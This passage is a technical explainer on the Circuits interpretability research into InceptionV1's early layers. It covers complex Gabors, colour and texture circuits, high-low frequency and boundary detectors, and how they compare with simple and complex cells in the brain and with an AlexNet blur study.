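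For an isolated edge, however, pooling provides tolerance only to position, and tolerance to contrast reversal still requires the opposite-sign filter. The odd filter described earlier, with weights of −0.58 and −0.78 on the left and 0.78 and 0.58 on the right, gives a zero or negative sum for an edge with its bright side on the left, wherever the edge falls. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the maximum over neighbouring positions is also zero.

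Pooling also makes the formula for |r| inexact, because the two members of a pair can reach their maximum at different positions. If r is 0.8 at one position and −0.6 at the next, the pair contributes 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Local response normalization then changes the values before they reach conv2d1, and the paired filters are never perfect opposites. The real neurons therefore only approximate the calculation in the table.

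### Union over cases

In this pattern, which the Circuits researchers call a union over cases, several neurons each detect one version of a feature, and a later neuron responds to any of them. The detector for dog heads facing left or right, much deeper in the network, uses the same pattern.

The union only approximates a logical "or", because weak responses add up. Four inputs at 0.3 contribute more than one input at 1. In a complex Gabor, the union also discards which side of an edge was dark, so any later neuron that depends on this information has to get it from other conv2d1 neurons.

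### Simple and complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, distinguished simple cells from complex cells. Simple cells have separate regions in which light excites or inhibits them, and Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a map of these regions would predict the response to any shape. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor* includes a further criterion, that excitation and inhibition balance in diffuse light, as they do in a filter whose weights sum to zero. Hubel and Wiesel called all other cells complex. Carandini (2006), in *What simple and complex cells compute*, recounts that complex cells responded to a stimulus at the right orientation wherever it lay in their receptive field. To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell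 sums several simple cells with similar preferred orientations but different receptive field profiles, which is the same operation as a union over cases.

Two studies from 1978 tested these ideas with gratings and flashed bars. The simple cells behaved much like a weighted sum followed by a threshold. One cell had an estimated threshold of 8 spikes per second, so a weighted sum of 12 would produce a firing rate of 4. A ReLU with a bias of −8 does the same. Cadena (2018) likewise approximates a simple cell with a Gabor-like filter and a ReLU, which is nearly the formula for a conv2d0 neuron.

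For complex cells, Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst (1978) proposed a model in which several filters each pass through a threshold before a final sum. Carandini illustrates it with four filters at phases 90 degrees apart, as in the table above. To test whether the filters were linear, Movshon and colleagues flashed two bars at once. A bright bar in the right place pushes one of the four filters well above its threshold, suppresses the opposite one, and leaves the other two barely active. The cell's response to a second bar then mostly reveals the profile of the activated filter. These profiles looked like simple receptive fields and correctly predicted which stripe widths the cell preferred. The receptive field of the whole cell could not predict this, because it lacked distinct light and dark regions.

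Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, proposed an energy model that squares the outputs of an even and an odd filter and adds them. Its response to a moving grating is constant because cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. Squaring also makes the response to a light bar the same as the response to a dark one. A conv2d1 neuron could do this too if the network squared its values after the ReLU, since ReLU(r)² + ReLU(−r)² = r². With ordinary ReLUs, its response has the 41% ripple. When contrast doubles, the energy quadruples, unless a square root follows, while the sum of ReLUs only doubles. More recent models still use squaring. Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for integrated affine quasi quadrature models of complex cells*, squares and sums the responses of model simple cells and then integrates over an area, which is a smoother counterpart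 to max pooling.

Neuroscientists also have a measure that could make the comparison numerical. They show a cell a drifting grating and divide the amplitude of the cell's response at the grating's frequency (F1) by its mean response (F0). *Binocular Neurons in Parastriate Cortex* classed cells with a ratio above 1 as simple and those below 1 as complex. Of its 37 neurons, 20 were simple, with most ratios between 1.6 and 2.0, and 17 were complex, with most between 0.2 and 0.6. A single idealized Gabor filter with a ReLU has a ratio of π/2, or 1.57, and a threshold above zero raises it towards 2. The sum in the table has a ratio of 0, because it repeats every quarter of a cycle and therefore has no component at the grating's frequency. Real complex cells are evidently less tolerant of position than this ideal. A researcher could calculate the ratio for all 64 conv2d1 neurons in a few minutes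 and see whether they also fall into two groups.

### Where the likeness stops

Movshon and colleagues showed from a complex cell's responses that it behaves as if it sums several linear filters, but they did not show which cells supply those filters. In InceptionV1, researchers can read the connections. The experiments also left out orientation tuning. Carandini reports that rotating the apparatus risked electrocution, so the researchers did it reluctantly and only once per cell.

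The cells also do things that this part of the network doesn't. Their sensitivity depends on the contrast in the surrounding area, and later models use a division to account for this. Local response normalization is also a division, but it doesn't measure contrast over an area. The cells respond to change over time, and Adelson and Bergen designed their filters to separate leftward from rightward motion. A network that receives one still photograph has no counterpart to this. Ma adds that the primary visual cortex receives strong feedback from higher areas and that its receptive fields vary with context. The weights of conv2d0 are the same for every image, and nothing in mixed3b can change them after training.

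Complex Gabors therefore resemble complex cells in that both sum rectified filters at different phases. The similarity is interesting because the two systems are so different, but it gives no reason to expect them to be alike in other ways.

### The rest of conv2d1

Conv2d1 also contains Gabor-like neurons that are less selective for orientation, low-frequency neurons, and colour-contrast detectors that tolerate more variation than those in conv2d0. The researchers left some neurons in the layer unsorted. The same kind of sum can explain much of this variety. Adding Gabor filters over a wider range of angles makes a neuron less selective for orientation, and adding a green-purple detector to its opposite gives a neuron that responds to the boundary whichever side is green. Low-frequency neurons must depend on conv2d0 filters that respond to broad changes in brightness, because a 1×1 filter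 can't combine positions into a wider pattern.

Negative weights can counteract this loss of selectivity. Suppose an edge detector's response is proportional to |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the edge and the detector's preferred orientation. At 45 degrees, it responds at 71% of its maximum. If a neuron has a positive connection from this detector and an equally strong negative connection from detectors at right angles to it, the neuron's output is ReLU(|cos θ| − |sin θ|). This is 0.37 at 30 degrees and zero from 45 to 90 degrees. The neuron also outputs zero when both orientations are equally strong, as in a woven texture.

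Olah and colleagues found this kind of inhibition in the line detectors of the next layer, conv2d2. Horizontal colour contrasts of every hue excite a horizontal line detector, and vertical ones inhibit it. The detector therefore responds more strongly to a line with different colours on its two sides and less strongly to a line whose colour changes along its length.

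## Layers three to five: lines, textures, colour and small shapes

Conv2d2 is the first layer whose weights can combine earlier features from different positions. Its 3×3 filters can detect a horizontal edge at the top of a patch together with a vertical edge at the side, which the 1×1 filters of conv2d1 can't. The two mixed layers combine larger parts in the same way, and some neurons in mixed3b respond to parted fur or very small heads.

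The evidence for these circuits is thinner than for curve detectors, to which Olah and colleagues applied seven kinds of test. They argued that the same tests would work for other features, but for most of the neurons below they only made a visualization, looked at photographs and examined the largest weights. Readers can partly check the choice of examples, because the researchers published each neuron's weights to the 50 neurons it connects to most strongly in the previous layer. These cover most of the 64 inputs of a conv2d2 neuron, but only about a fifth of the 256 inputs of a mixed3b neuron.

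### Edges arranged into lines and tiny shapes

About a quarter of conv2d2's 192 neurons detect lines. They respond most strongly to a single line that is longer than the short patch of stripes a Gabor filter detects. Suppose a line detector receives input from a horizontal edge detector through a 3×3 grid of weights, with +1 in the three cells of the middle row and −0.5 in the other six. A line along the middle row gives 3, stripes that activate all nine cells give 3 − 3 = 0, and a short line that reaches only two cells of the middle row gives 2. The real neurons also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their feature, such as a small curve that touches the preferred line. They separate these patterns less sharply than the example does, because the cells are 4 pixels apart and each input covers 11 pixels, so a single line also partly activates the rows above and below it.

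Other shapes need a different edge orientation in each cell. Olah and colleagues compare two such neurons, one that detects a tiny circle and one that detects lines spreading out from a point. In each cell, the circle detector responds to edges perpendicular to a line drawn from the centre of the grid to that cell, and the diverging-lines detector responds to edges parallel to it.

| Cell | Edge for the circle | Edge for diverging lines |
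|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom middle | horizontal | vertical |
| Left and right middle | vertical | horizontal |
| Top right and bottom left | falling to the right | rising to the right |
| Top left and bottom right | rising to the right | falling to the right |

Turning every edge by 90 degrees therefore converts one circuit into the other. The outer cells lie 4 to 6 pixels from the centre, so the circle is roughly 10 pixels across. Conv2d2 has only one such circle detector, which is enough because a circle looks the same at every angle.

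A quarter of the circle's arrangement makes a tiny curve. A corner is nearly the same on such a small grid, because both shapes have a horizontal edge at the top and a vertical edge at the side, and they differ mainly in the cell between those edges. A detector for either shape can therefore easily respond to the other.

The feature visualizations fit this account, since the curves in them are made of short Gabor-like segments. However, Olah and colleagues show the weights of one neuron for the circle and one for the diverging lines, and they report no test with drawn circles or starbursts.

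### Textures

The same inputs can produce a texture detector if the weights are similar at every position. If the horizontal edge detector had a weight of +1 in all nine cells, stripes would produce an output of 9 and a single line only 3. Adding a vertical edge detector with the same weights would produce a neuron that prefers hatching. Conv2d2 has neurons for hatched, Gabor-like, coarse and fine textures. The researchers named these neurons mainly from pictures, and the weights in this example are only one way to build them. A few neurons respond to different textures on the two sides of their receptive field, as the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a do more clearly.

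### Three colour circuits

The circuit from colour contrast to lines, described earlier, responds to the direction of a colour change regardless of which colours are involved. If the neurons for red above green and for blue above yellow both have a weight of +1 to a horizontal line detector, either pair adds the same amount. This is another union over cases, here over hues. Olah and colleagues illustrate it with one roughly horizontal line detector and one vertical one.

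Contrast detectors also combine into colour centre-surround neurons, which first appear in conv2d2. To detect a green spot on purple, a neuron needs "green left, purple right" on the right-hand side of the spot and the reverse on the left-hand side. A simplified version has four contrast detectors, 90 degrees apart. Each has a weight of +1 on the side where its boundary occurs in a green spot on purple, and −1 on the opposite side. A green spot on purple activates all four on their +1 sides, for a total of 4. A purple spot on green activates all four on their −1 sides, for a total of −4, which the ReLU sets to zero. Reversing every weight gives a detector for the purple spot. A straight boundary between green and purple activates only one of the four detectors, and plain green activates none.

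Olah and colleagues found this pattern in the weights from several green-purple contrast detectors to centre-surround neurons of both kinds. The contrast detectors' responses depend on the orientation of the colour boundary, which the circuit discards while keeping the hue.

The third circuit connects centre-surround neurons in one layer to centre-surround neurons in a later one. Each later neuron is excited by the earlier neuron with the same hue and inhibited by those with slightly different hues, which makes it more selective. Suppose the earlier neurons are 60 degrees apart on the colour wheel, and each one's response falls off as the cosine of the difference in hue, with negative values set to zero. A hue 60 degrees away from the one a neuron responds to most still produces half its maximum response. If a later neuron has a weight of +1 from the matching neuron and −0.5 from the neighbour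 on either side, the matching hue produces 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, and a hue 60 degrees away produces 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

In the earliest layers, very different hues also inhibit. In later layers, their weights are close to zero, presumably because earlier neurons have already separated them and only similar hues remain easy to confuse. Olah and colleagues acknowledge selecting these neurons for their simple weights. Other neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated connections, so the diagram shows the pattern in its clearest form but does not show how common it is.

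### Black and white as the absence of colour

Before mixed3a, colour-contrast detectors compare a hue with its near opposite, such as blue with yellow. From mixed3a on, many colour detectors compare a colour with no colour at all. This requires neurons that respond to the absence of something, and the Circuits researchers found a simple circuit for it. Almost all of the large weights of their example neuron are negative and come from colour detectors. They summarized it as NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …), which as a formula is

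y = ReLU(b − w₁·c₁ − w₂·c₂ − …)

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the activations of the colour detectors, the w's are positive numbers, and b is the bias. The colour detectors have been through a ReLU, so their activations are never negative and these terms can only lower the sum. Without positive inputs from elsewhere, the neuron can fire only if b is positive.

If b = 2 and every w is 1, a grey patch leaves all the colour detectors at 0 and the neuron outputs 2. A strongly red patch that activates one detector at 3 gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the output is 0. Adding strong blue lowers the sum further but leaves the output at 0, as a logical "or" would. Faint colours don't fit the logical "or", because two detectors active at 0.5 each lower the output only to 1. Dynamically Typed therefore describes the arithmetic more closely than the logical formula does when it says that more colour in the input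 makes black and white less likely.

The weights in the diagram are expanded weights, which ignore the ReLU in the bottleneck. This omission matters less here than in most circuits. Mixed3a's nine neurons for black and white vs. colour are all in the 5×5 branch, where 192 inputs pass through 16 bottleneck channels. One channel could add up the colour detectors and pass the total to the neuron with a negative weight. The bottleneck's ReLU would leave that total unchanged, because it is never negative unless the channel's bias makes it so. A negative expanded weight can also mean that an input merely cancels another, but this neuron has few inputs with large positive weights to cancel.

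This account is based on the largest weights of one example. It would be easy to test. If it is correct, the neuron should have a positive bias and respond to a plain grey square as well as to a black and white photograph. If the neuron did not respond to the grey square, some of its smaller positive weights would have to matter.

The family distinguishes black and white on one side from colour on the other. Olah and colleagues explain its weights with two groups of inputs, one for colour in general and one for black and white, whose arrangement rotates from neuron to neuron. *Visualizing Weights* cites the family as a prominent example of a few such factors explaining a whole set of neurons. The bottleneck limits the nine neurons to mixtures of the same 16 combinations of inputs, but they could still have nine entirely different sets of weights, so the bottleneck doesn't explain why so few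 factors are enough.

Later layers may use these neurons to recognize greyscale photographs, which could be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. One later neuron detects black and white portraits.

### Small circles, eyes and triangles

Mixed3a detects small circles by combining conv2d2's tiny curve detectors and its tiny circle detector. Each curve detector has positive weights where its curve would lie on the circle's outline, so one for a curve bulging to the right has them on the right. The grid cells are now 8 pixels apart, so the ring of curves is about 16 pixels across in a 3×3 filter and 32 in the outer cells of a 5×5 filter. Olah and colleagues found the same arrangement later in the network, where larger curve detectors combine into detectors for larger circles.

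The researchers describe small circle detectors and eye detectors together, as products of the same kind of circuit. The weights explain why an eye, which is small and round with a curved outline, would excite such a neuron, but not why a button or a berry wouldn't. The name "eye detector" therefore depends mostly on which photographs activate the neuron.

The best test of whether a circle detector adds up separate arcs comes from another network, AlexNet. In their 2022 pruning study, Hamblin and colleagues examined a neuron in its fourth convolutional layer that seemed to detect concentric circles. They drew 90-degree arcs of many sizes at many angles and found that these generally excited the neuron. They then kept only the kernels that mattered most for its response to one arc. The reduced circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other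 angles. A second circuit, extracted for an arc at another angle, behaved the same way. The two circuits shared fewer than a tenth of their combined kernels.

Each circuit was bound to respond to its own arc, because the researchers chose its kernels for that response. It was more informative that the circuits also responded to arcs of other sizes but not to arcs at other angles, as expected if the neuron sums separate arc detectors that each tolerate changes of size. Hamblin and colleagues also tried right-angled corners in place of arcs. These inhibited the neuron, again through largely separate circuits for different angles, so the neuron distinguishes circles from squares. This is strong evidence about one AlexNet neuron, and it makes the weight diagrams for InceptionV1 more believable, although it doesn't test them.

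Triangle detectors in mixed3a combine conv2d2's line detectors with "shifted line" detectors, which respond most to a line that is off-centre. The name "triangle detector" fits their incoming weights, which pick out three sides, but it fits their outgoing weights less well. Mixed3b often uses their output only to detect several edges at once, or combines it with many other inputs to detect the convex outline of an object. The researchers noticed the same about other neurons that detect angles.

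If each side contributes 1 and the bias is −0.5, a triangle gives 2.5, an angle with two sides gives 1.5, and a single line gives 0.5, so the neuron fires for all three. The bias would have to be −2 or lower for the neuron not to fire for the angle or the line. A feature visualization shows what produces the strongest response, so it would show a triangle in either case.

### A black and white centre

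The circuit for mixed3b:208, the black and white centre detector, has the same form as the one for a green spot on purple, with black and white replacing green and colour replacing purple. *Visualizing Weights* shows only its five strongest inputs from mixed3a and, of its 192 inputs from conv2d2, the eighteen with the largest expanded weights.

Suppose four mixed3a neurons surround the centre, and each subtracts the colour in the centre from the colour on its outer side, then applies a ReLU. Mixed3b:208 adds their outputs. Multiplying out the weights gives +1 for colour at each of the four outer positions and −4 in the centre. This large negative value is hard to see in the weights from any single mixed3a neuron, because each contributes only a quarter of it.

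The expanded weights also exaggerate how strongly colour in the centre inhibits the neuron. If the colour signal is 1 in the centre, 5 on the right and 0 elsewhere, the expanded weights give 5 − 4 = 1. In the network, the neuron on the right computes 5 − 1 = 4, and the other three compute −1 and so output 0, which makes the total 4. The expanded weights get the direction of the effect right, but they count inhibition from neurons that aren't active.

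### Fur and small heads

Mixed3b's oriented fur detectors respond to fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head. They take input from texture detectors in mixed3a that the researchers call fur precursors. The weights place precursors with different slants on different sides, so the strands converge along a line. The diverging-lines neuron in conv2d2 is similar, but it uses edges instead of patches of texture. A parting has a direction, however, so the layer needs several copies of the fur detector at different angles.

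The researchers selected this circuit as an example and again showed it from its largest weights. Fur detectors also appeared in the network that Olah and colleagues built to be symmetric under rotation. This suggests that fur detectors are useful for classifying ImageNet photographs, but it doesn't confirm how InceptionV1 computes them. The researchers thought that fur detectors were probably specific to ImageNet, which has many dog categories. If so, a network trained on photographs of places should have few or none.

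Mixed3b's early head detectors are the most object-like neurons in the first five layers. They can respond only to very small heads, since no mixed3b neuron receives input from more than 91 by 91 pixels. They may be built from the eye detectors and fur textures of mixed3a, but the researchers illustrated a circuit only for fur, not for heads. A dark spot in a furry patch might be enough to activate one of these neurons. Drawings that add or remove an eye, an outline and a fur texture one at a time would show which of these features are necessary to activate the neuron.

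### The neurons nobody could describe

Many of the mixed3b neurons that the researchers couldn't sort, including the partial detectors of animal body parts, have no good description, which the researchers called frustrating. These neurons respond to something more complicated than an edge, a colour or a texture, but less specific than an object.

These unclassified neurons may detect intermediate features that no ordinary word describes. For example, a paw detector two layers later may need an input that responds to paws, twigs and fingers alike, with other inputs to rule out the twigs. Alternatively, each neuron may represent parts of several ordinary features. Gorton found this in a conv2d1 neuron that the researchers had also failed to classify, which split into brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. A better vocabulary would help only in the first case.

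Software can sort the features in mixed3b without a name for each one. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a model on the layer's responses to 32 versions of each photograph, made from 16 rotations and their mirror images. The model used the activity at one point in the original photograph to reconstruct the activity at the matching point in every version. It did this by combining a limited number of learned features, each with a separate pattern of activity for every version. Comparing those patterns shows a feature's symmetry. One line feature had the same pattern after a rotation of 180 degrees, while the curve features repeated only after 360, as expected for these shapes.

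When Gorton plotted the features on a map that places similar ones close together, they formed clusters that largely matched the families from 2020. One cluster held both divots and corners and ran gradually from curved to angular, which suggests the border between the two families is a matter of convention. The clusters were clearer than those from a standard sparse autoencoder, but the comparison slightly favoured the new model. Gorton measured similarity between its features after rotating or flipping one to match the other as well as possible, so rotated copies were bound to end up together, and didn't do this for the standard autoencoder. The method also sorts learned features rather than neurons, so even when it finds order in the layer, the individual neurons that the researchers couldn't explain remain as hard to describe as before.

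## From changes in texture to object boundaries

Fifteen of mixed3a's 256 neurons are high-low frequency detectors, which respond most strongly to fine texture on one side of their receptive field and coarse or blurred texture on the other. The name refers to spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in a given width of the image. A bird's feathers in sharp focus have a high spatial frequency, and the out-of-focus hedge behind it has a low one.

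The researchers had not expected to find these neurons, unlike curve detectors, which neuroscientists had already found in animals. *Zoom In* describes the family as confusing at first but seemingly simple in retrospect. The family was a useful test of the circuits approach, because a method that could explain only the features people already expected would miss much of a network.

### What the fifteen neurons respond to

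The researchers began with feature visualizations. Each image had a busy pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other, and the angle of the boundary varied between neurons. To check whether anything else excites 3a:136, they optimized a set of images with the diversity term, and every image still had the contrast between busy and smooth. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* takes this as fairly good evidence that the neurons have no other preferences. The result is evidence against a second pattern that excites the neuron just as strongly, but not against one that excites it more weakly.

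The photographs that activated 3a:136 most fit the same description. Many had a highly textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. A camera lens is sharpest at one distance, so an object's outline often coincides with a change in texture, even where the object and the background have the same colour. In photographs without a blurred background, the neuron fired where an MP3 player's brushed metal met its shiny screen, and at the text of a watermark. It therefore detects changes in texture, which often but not always mark the boundary of an object.

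In a photograph, brightness and colour usually change along with texture at an object's edge, so the researchers also used drawn images that varied the orientation of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and the family covered all 360 degrees. A line looks the same after a 180-degree turn, but these boundaries need the full range because the turn swaps their fine and coarse sides.

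Every drawn image had texture on both sides of the boundary, so the test doesn't show how the neurons respond to a plain edge between black and white or to a textured area beside a blank one.

### How the weights produce the contrast

The neurons could get their orientation in two ways. Conv2d2 might already contain neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse in a particular direction, and mixed3a would only refine their output. Complex Gabors get their orientation this way, from Gabor filters that are already oriented. Alternatively, conv2d2 might detect only how fine a texture is, and the arrangement of the weights into mixed3a would supply the direction.

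The weights support the second explanation. Most of the conv2d2 neurons with large weights to 3a:110 fall into two groups, one that responds to fine textures in general and one that responds to coarse textures. One group excites 3a:110 from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups feed the other high-low frequency detectors, with the weights rotated to match each detector's orientation. Olah and colleagues regard this as probably the simplest kind of circuit that produces rotated copies, because only the weights rotate.

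To check the grouping, the researchers applied one-sided NMF to the weights of six detectors. It gave a high-frequency (HF) factor and a low-frequency (LF) factor, each a weighted list of input neurons. They did this for conv2d2 and again for conv2d1, one layer further back. These are the five leading weights in each list:

| Input layer | Factor | Leading weights |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | HF | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 |
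| conv2d2 | LF | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | HF | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
| conv2d1 | LF | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

Only weights within the same row can be meaningfully compared, because doubling all the weights in a list and halving the matching spatial pattern would leave the product unchanged. The HF factor's larger numbers therefore don't mean that it has more influence. The HF factor does depend more heavily on its top neurons than the LF factor does. In conv2d2, its fifth weight is 59% of its first, compared with 77% for the LF factor.

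To test what the two NMF factors respond to, the researchers made images with a single texture, varied its frequency and angle, and calculated each factor's response. The HF factor responded to high frequencies and the LF factor to low ones, as predicted, and the angle made little difference. This is better evidence than getting two factors, which proves little because NMF always produces as many components as the researcher asks for.

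The wavelengths in this test ranged from the full width of the image to a tenth of it. If the images had the standard width of 224 pixels, the shortest wavelength was about 22 pixels, slightly more than the 19 pixels that a conv2d2 neuron covers. In that case, the test left out textures as fine as a hummingbird's feathers.

The spatial patterns of the two factors are nearly exact opposites, so where one excites a detector, the other inhibits it. The weights in each column also follow a 1-2-1 pattern, which reminded the researchers of the Sobel filter, whose columns are (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1). The Sobel filter is a standard way to find edges in brightness, and the same arrangement applied to the two texture factors finds places where the texture changes.

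A simplified detector for fine texture on the left needs only two positions. If h is the response of the HF factor and l that of the LF factor, its output is

y = ReLU(h_left − h_right + l_right − l_left)

Suppose feathers give h = 4 and l = 1, a blurred hedge gives h = 0 and l = 3, and a blank wall gives h = 0 and l = 0.

| Left | Right | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| feathers | hedge | 4 − 0 + 3 − 1 = 6 | 6 |
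| hedge | feathers | 0 − 4 + 1 − 3 = −6 | 0 |
| feathers | feathers | 4 − 4 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| feathers | wall | 4 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 3 | 3 |

The LF factor makes the detector respond twice as strongly when the feathers are beside a coarse pattern as when they are beside a blank area.

Because the two spatial patterns are opposites, the formula can be shortened. If d = h − l is the fineness of a texture, the output is ReLU(d_left − d_right). In this form, the detector compares a single input signal, d, between the two sides. The split into two factors comes from the constraint in one-sided NMF.

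The weights from conv2d2:181 fit the second explanation, although two general texture factors don't fully describe what this neuron detects. It already responds to a contrast between two textures, which could be evidence for the first explanation, in which the orientation comes from the earlier layer. But if 3a:70 used that contrast directly, its weights from conv2d2:181 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle of the grid, where the boundary lies. Instead, they resemble the weights from the other neurons in the HF factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The researchers suggest that conv2d2:181 may just respond more strongly to fine textures.

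The HF factor, too, responds to more than frequency. It responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why these are the only colours on the fine side of the feature visualizations.

### How boundary detectors use the contrast

In mixed3b, high-low frequency detectors contribute to neurons for bumps, divots, lines, curves and a few textures. They seem to be used mainly in object boundary detectors, which respond where one object meets another or the background. In feature visualizations, boundary detectors can look like ordinary edge or curve detectors, but their weights show that they combine several cues.

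The boundary detector 3b:345 responds to vertical boundaries. High-low frequency detectors, edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and end-of-line detectors all excite it. Line ends are a useful cue because a line in the background stops where an object covers it. Any one of these cues can appear where there is no boundary, since a shadow can produce an edge and a watermark can produce a change in texture, but several cues appear together without a boundary less often.

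The neuron's weights and bias determine how many cues it needs to fire. If each of the four cues contributed 1 and the bias were −1.5, it would need at least two. With a bias of −0.5, one cue would be enough, and 3b:345 would fire at watermarks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports no test of this, but a researcher could test it by drawing boundaries with one cue at a time and then with two.

The positive weights from the high-low frequency detectors form a vertical line in the grid. Some come from detectors that respond most to fine texture on the left and others from detectors that respond most to it on the right, so this cue excites 3b:345 about equally whichever side is finer. This is another union over cases, and it suits a boundary detector because the object in focus can be on either side. The researchers found the same pattern in 3b:376, 3b:368 and 3b:151. When they grouped the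 inputs by boundary angle, regardless of which side was finer, the weights within each group were very similar.

A boundary detector may still prefer one side because of its other inputs. Gorton found that 3b:376 responds to boundaries but prefers fur on one side. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of learned features, appeared to split this neuron into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same angle. The similar weights therefore show only that the change in frequency doesn't determine which side the neuron prefers.

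Negative weights from the same family inhibit a neuron when the texture changes where the object should be continuous. Such weights help shape 3b:314, which detects a double boundary. It has strong positive weights where its boundaries should be and strong negative weights where a boundary at that angle would interrupt the object.

To measure how the next layer uses the whole family of high-low frequency detectors, the researchers ranked mixed3b neurons by the L2 norm of their weights from all of these detectors. Eight of the top 20 take part in some form of boundary detection. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes boundary detection as by far the family's primary use, which slightly overstates a result of eight out of 20. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the share of boundary detectors in mixed3b as a whole. If they made up 10% of the layer, we would expect about two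 in the top 20 by chance.

The Circuits researchers thought that the high-low frequency detectors probably existed because the boundary detectors used them, since training develops a feature only if later layers can use it. Removing the fifteen high-low frequency detectors and measuring how much worse the boundary detectors became would test part of this idea. Through mixed3b, the fifteen also contribute to detectors for more complex object shapes in mixed4a, beyond early vision. That layer has four larger high-low frequency detectors of its own.

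### When the expanded weights cancel

Expanded weights give a misleading picture of this circuit, because they leave out the ReLUs. Let L and R be the fineness of the texture on the left and right. Two opposite high-low frequency detectors compute

A = ReLU(L − R) and B = ReLU(R − L)

and a boundary detector adds them. As with a pair of opposite Gabor filters, the total is

A + B = |L − R|

Feathers (3) beside a blurred hedge (−3) therefore give 6 whichever side they are on, and two equal textures give 0.

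Without the ReLUs, the total is (L − R) + (R − L) = 0 for every image. L has a weight of +1 through A and −1 through B, and the two cancel. The boundary detector in this example depends only on texture two layers back, but the expanded weights suggest that this texture has no effect on it.

*Visualizing Weights* illustrates this with conv2d2:89 and 3b:345. The conv2d2 neuron strongly influences several of the high-low frequency detectors that feed 3b:345, but its expanded weights to 3b:345 are nearly zero. In a real network the cancellation is rarely complete. If the boundary detector had a weight of 1 from A and 0.8 from B, the expanded weight of L would be 0.2. A researcher who ranked connections by size would probably leave this one out of the diagram, even though it results from two strong connections.

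The gradient for a single image is more informative. When the feathers are on the left, only A is active, so the gradient is +1 for L and −1 for R. The signs reverse when the feathers are on the right. Making the left side finer therefore excites the boundary detector if the left is already the finer side, and inhibits it if the right side is finer. Averaging the gradients over many photographs could bring back the original problem, since the two cases would cancel if they were equally common. Grouping the gradients by typical case before summarizing them avoids this.

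It also helps to keep separate totals for the positive and negative routes, which here would be +1 and −1 instead of 0. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* mentions treating positive and negative influences separately when connecting layers that aren't adjacent. Separate totals show that both kinds of influence exist, but to find out which images produce each one, a researcher has to look at the neurons in between.

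### Blur boundaries in AlexNet

Entezari and Bair published a feature of this kind in December 2019, about eleven weeks before the Circuits researchers published *Zoom In*. Their paper, *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, reported neurons in AlexNet that respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. They called these neurons blur-contrast boundary units.

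Entezari and Bair started from an experiment on monkeys. In *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4*, Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy (2018) recorded 65 neurons in V4, an intermediate stage of the macaque visual cortex, and found that 11 responded best to shapes with moderately blurred outlines. An animal can be shown only a limited number of images during such a recording, so it was unclear what these neurons would respond to best in natural scenes. With a neural network, Entezari and Bair could use the same kind of shapes and then search millions of patches from photographs.

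The test images were 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations and seven levels of blur, 2,534 images in total. A neuron passed the strict test if it responded most to an intermediate level of blur and its average response at that level was higher than every response to the unblurred shapes and to the most blurred ones. A looser test compared only the averages. Of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's second convolutional layer, 28 passed the looser test, and seven of those also passed the strict one. Most of the seven preferred blur across their whole receptive field. Only one, number 41, responded to a boundary, with a blurred or blank area at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right. The patches that suppressed it most had the opposite arrangement.

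Entezari and Bair recognized that the shapes were poorly suited to finding blur-boundary detectors, because blurring a whole shape removes fine detail from both sides of the receptive field. If that takes away 3 units of excitation on one side and 3 units of inhibition on the other, the neuron's response doesn't change. They therefore looked at the patches, out of about 36 million, that most excited and most suppressed each of the 256 neurons. They counted 36 neurons that were mainly blur-boundary detectors and another 16 that were partly so.

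The 36 neurons make up 14% of their layer, while the high-low frequency detectors make up 5.9% of mixed3a. The percentages are hard to compare, because both teams sorted neurons partly by eye and Entezari and Bair's category is broader. One neuron in that category preferred small red objects against a plain whitish area, which has more to do with colour and blankness than with coarse texture. Still, the two categories clearly overlap. The Circuits researchers later found high-low frequency detectors in the second convolutional layer of AlexNet, and *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) notes a close parallel in mice.

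*High-Low Frequency Detectors* doesn't cite the AlexNet study, and the two teams may well have found the feature independently. Entezari and Bair published it first, along with its likely use in separating objects from their backgrounds. They listed three questions for later work: which circuits create the selectivity, how deeper layers use it, and which artificial images would reveal it best. In InceptionV1, the Circuits researchers traced the circuit back to two texture factors and forward to the boundary detectors, and their drawn images included the boundary between two frequencies that the blurred shapes lacked.

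## Testing an explanation in full: curve detectors

The ten curve detectors of mixed3b are the most closely studied neurons in InceptionV1. Each one responds to curves at a particular orientation and fires less as the curve rotates away from that orientation. The Circuits researchers chose them to help settle whether neurons in later layers detect anything a person could name. Many people in the field doubted this, though most accepted that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and they are easy to draw, so researchers can run controlled experiments with them.

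The researchers defined the curve detector family narrowly, leaving out neurons that use curves to detect something larger, such as a circle or an S-shape, and neurons that detect lines or sharp corners.

### Four claims and seven kinds of evidence

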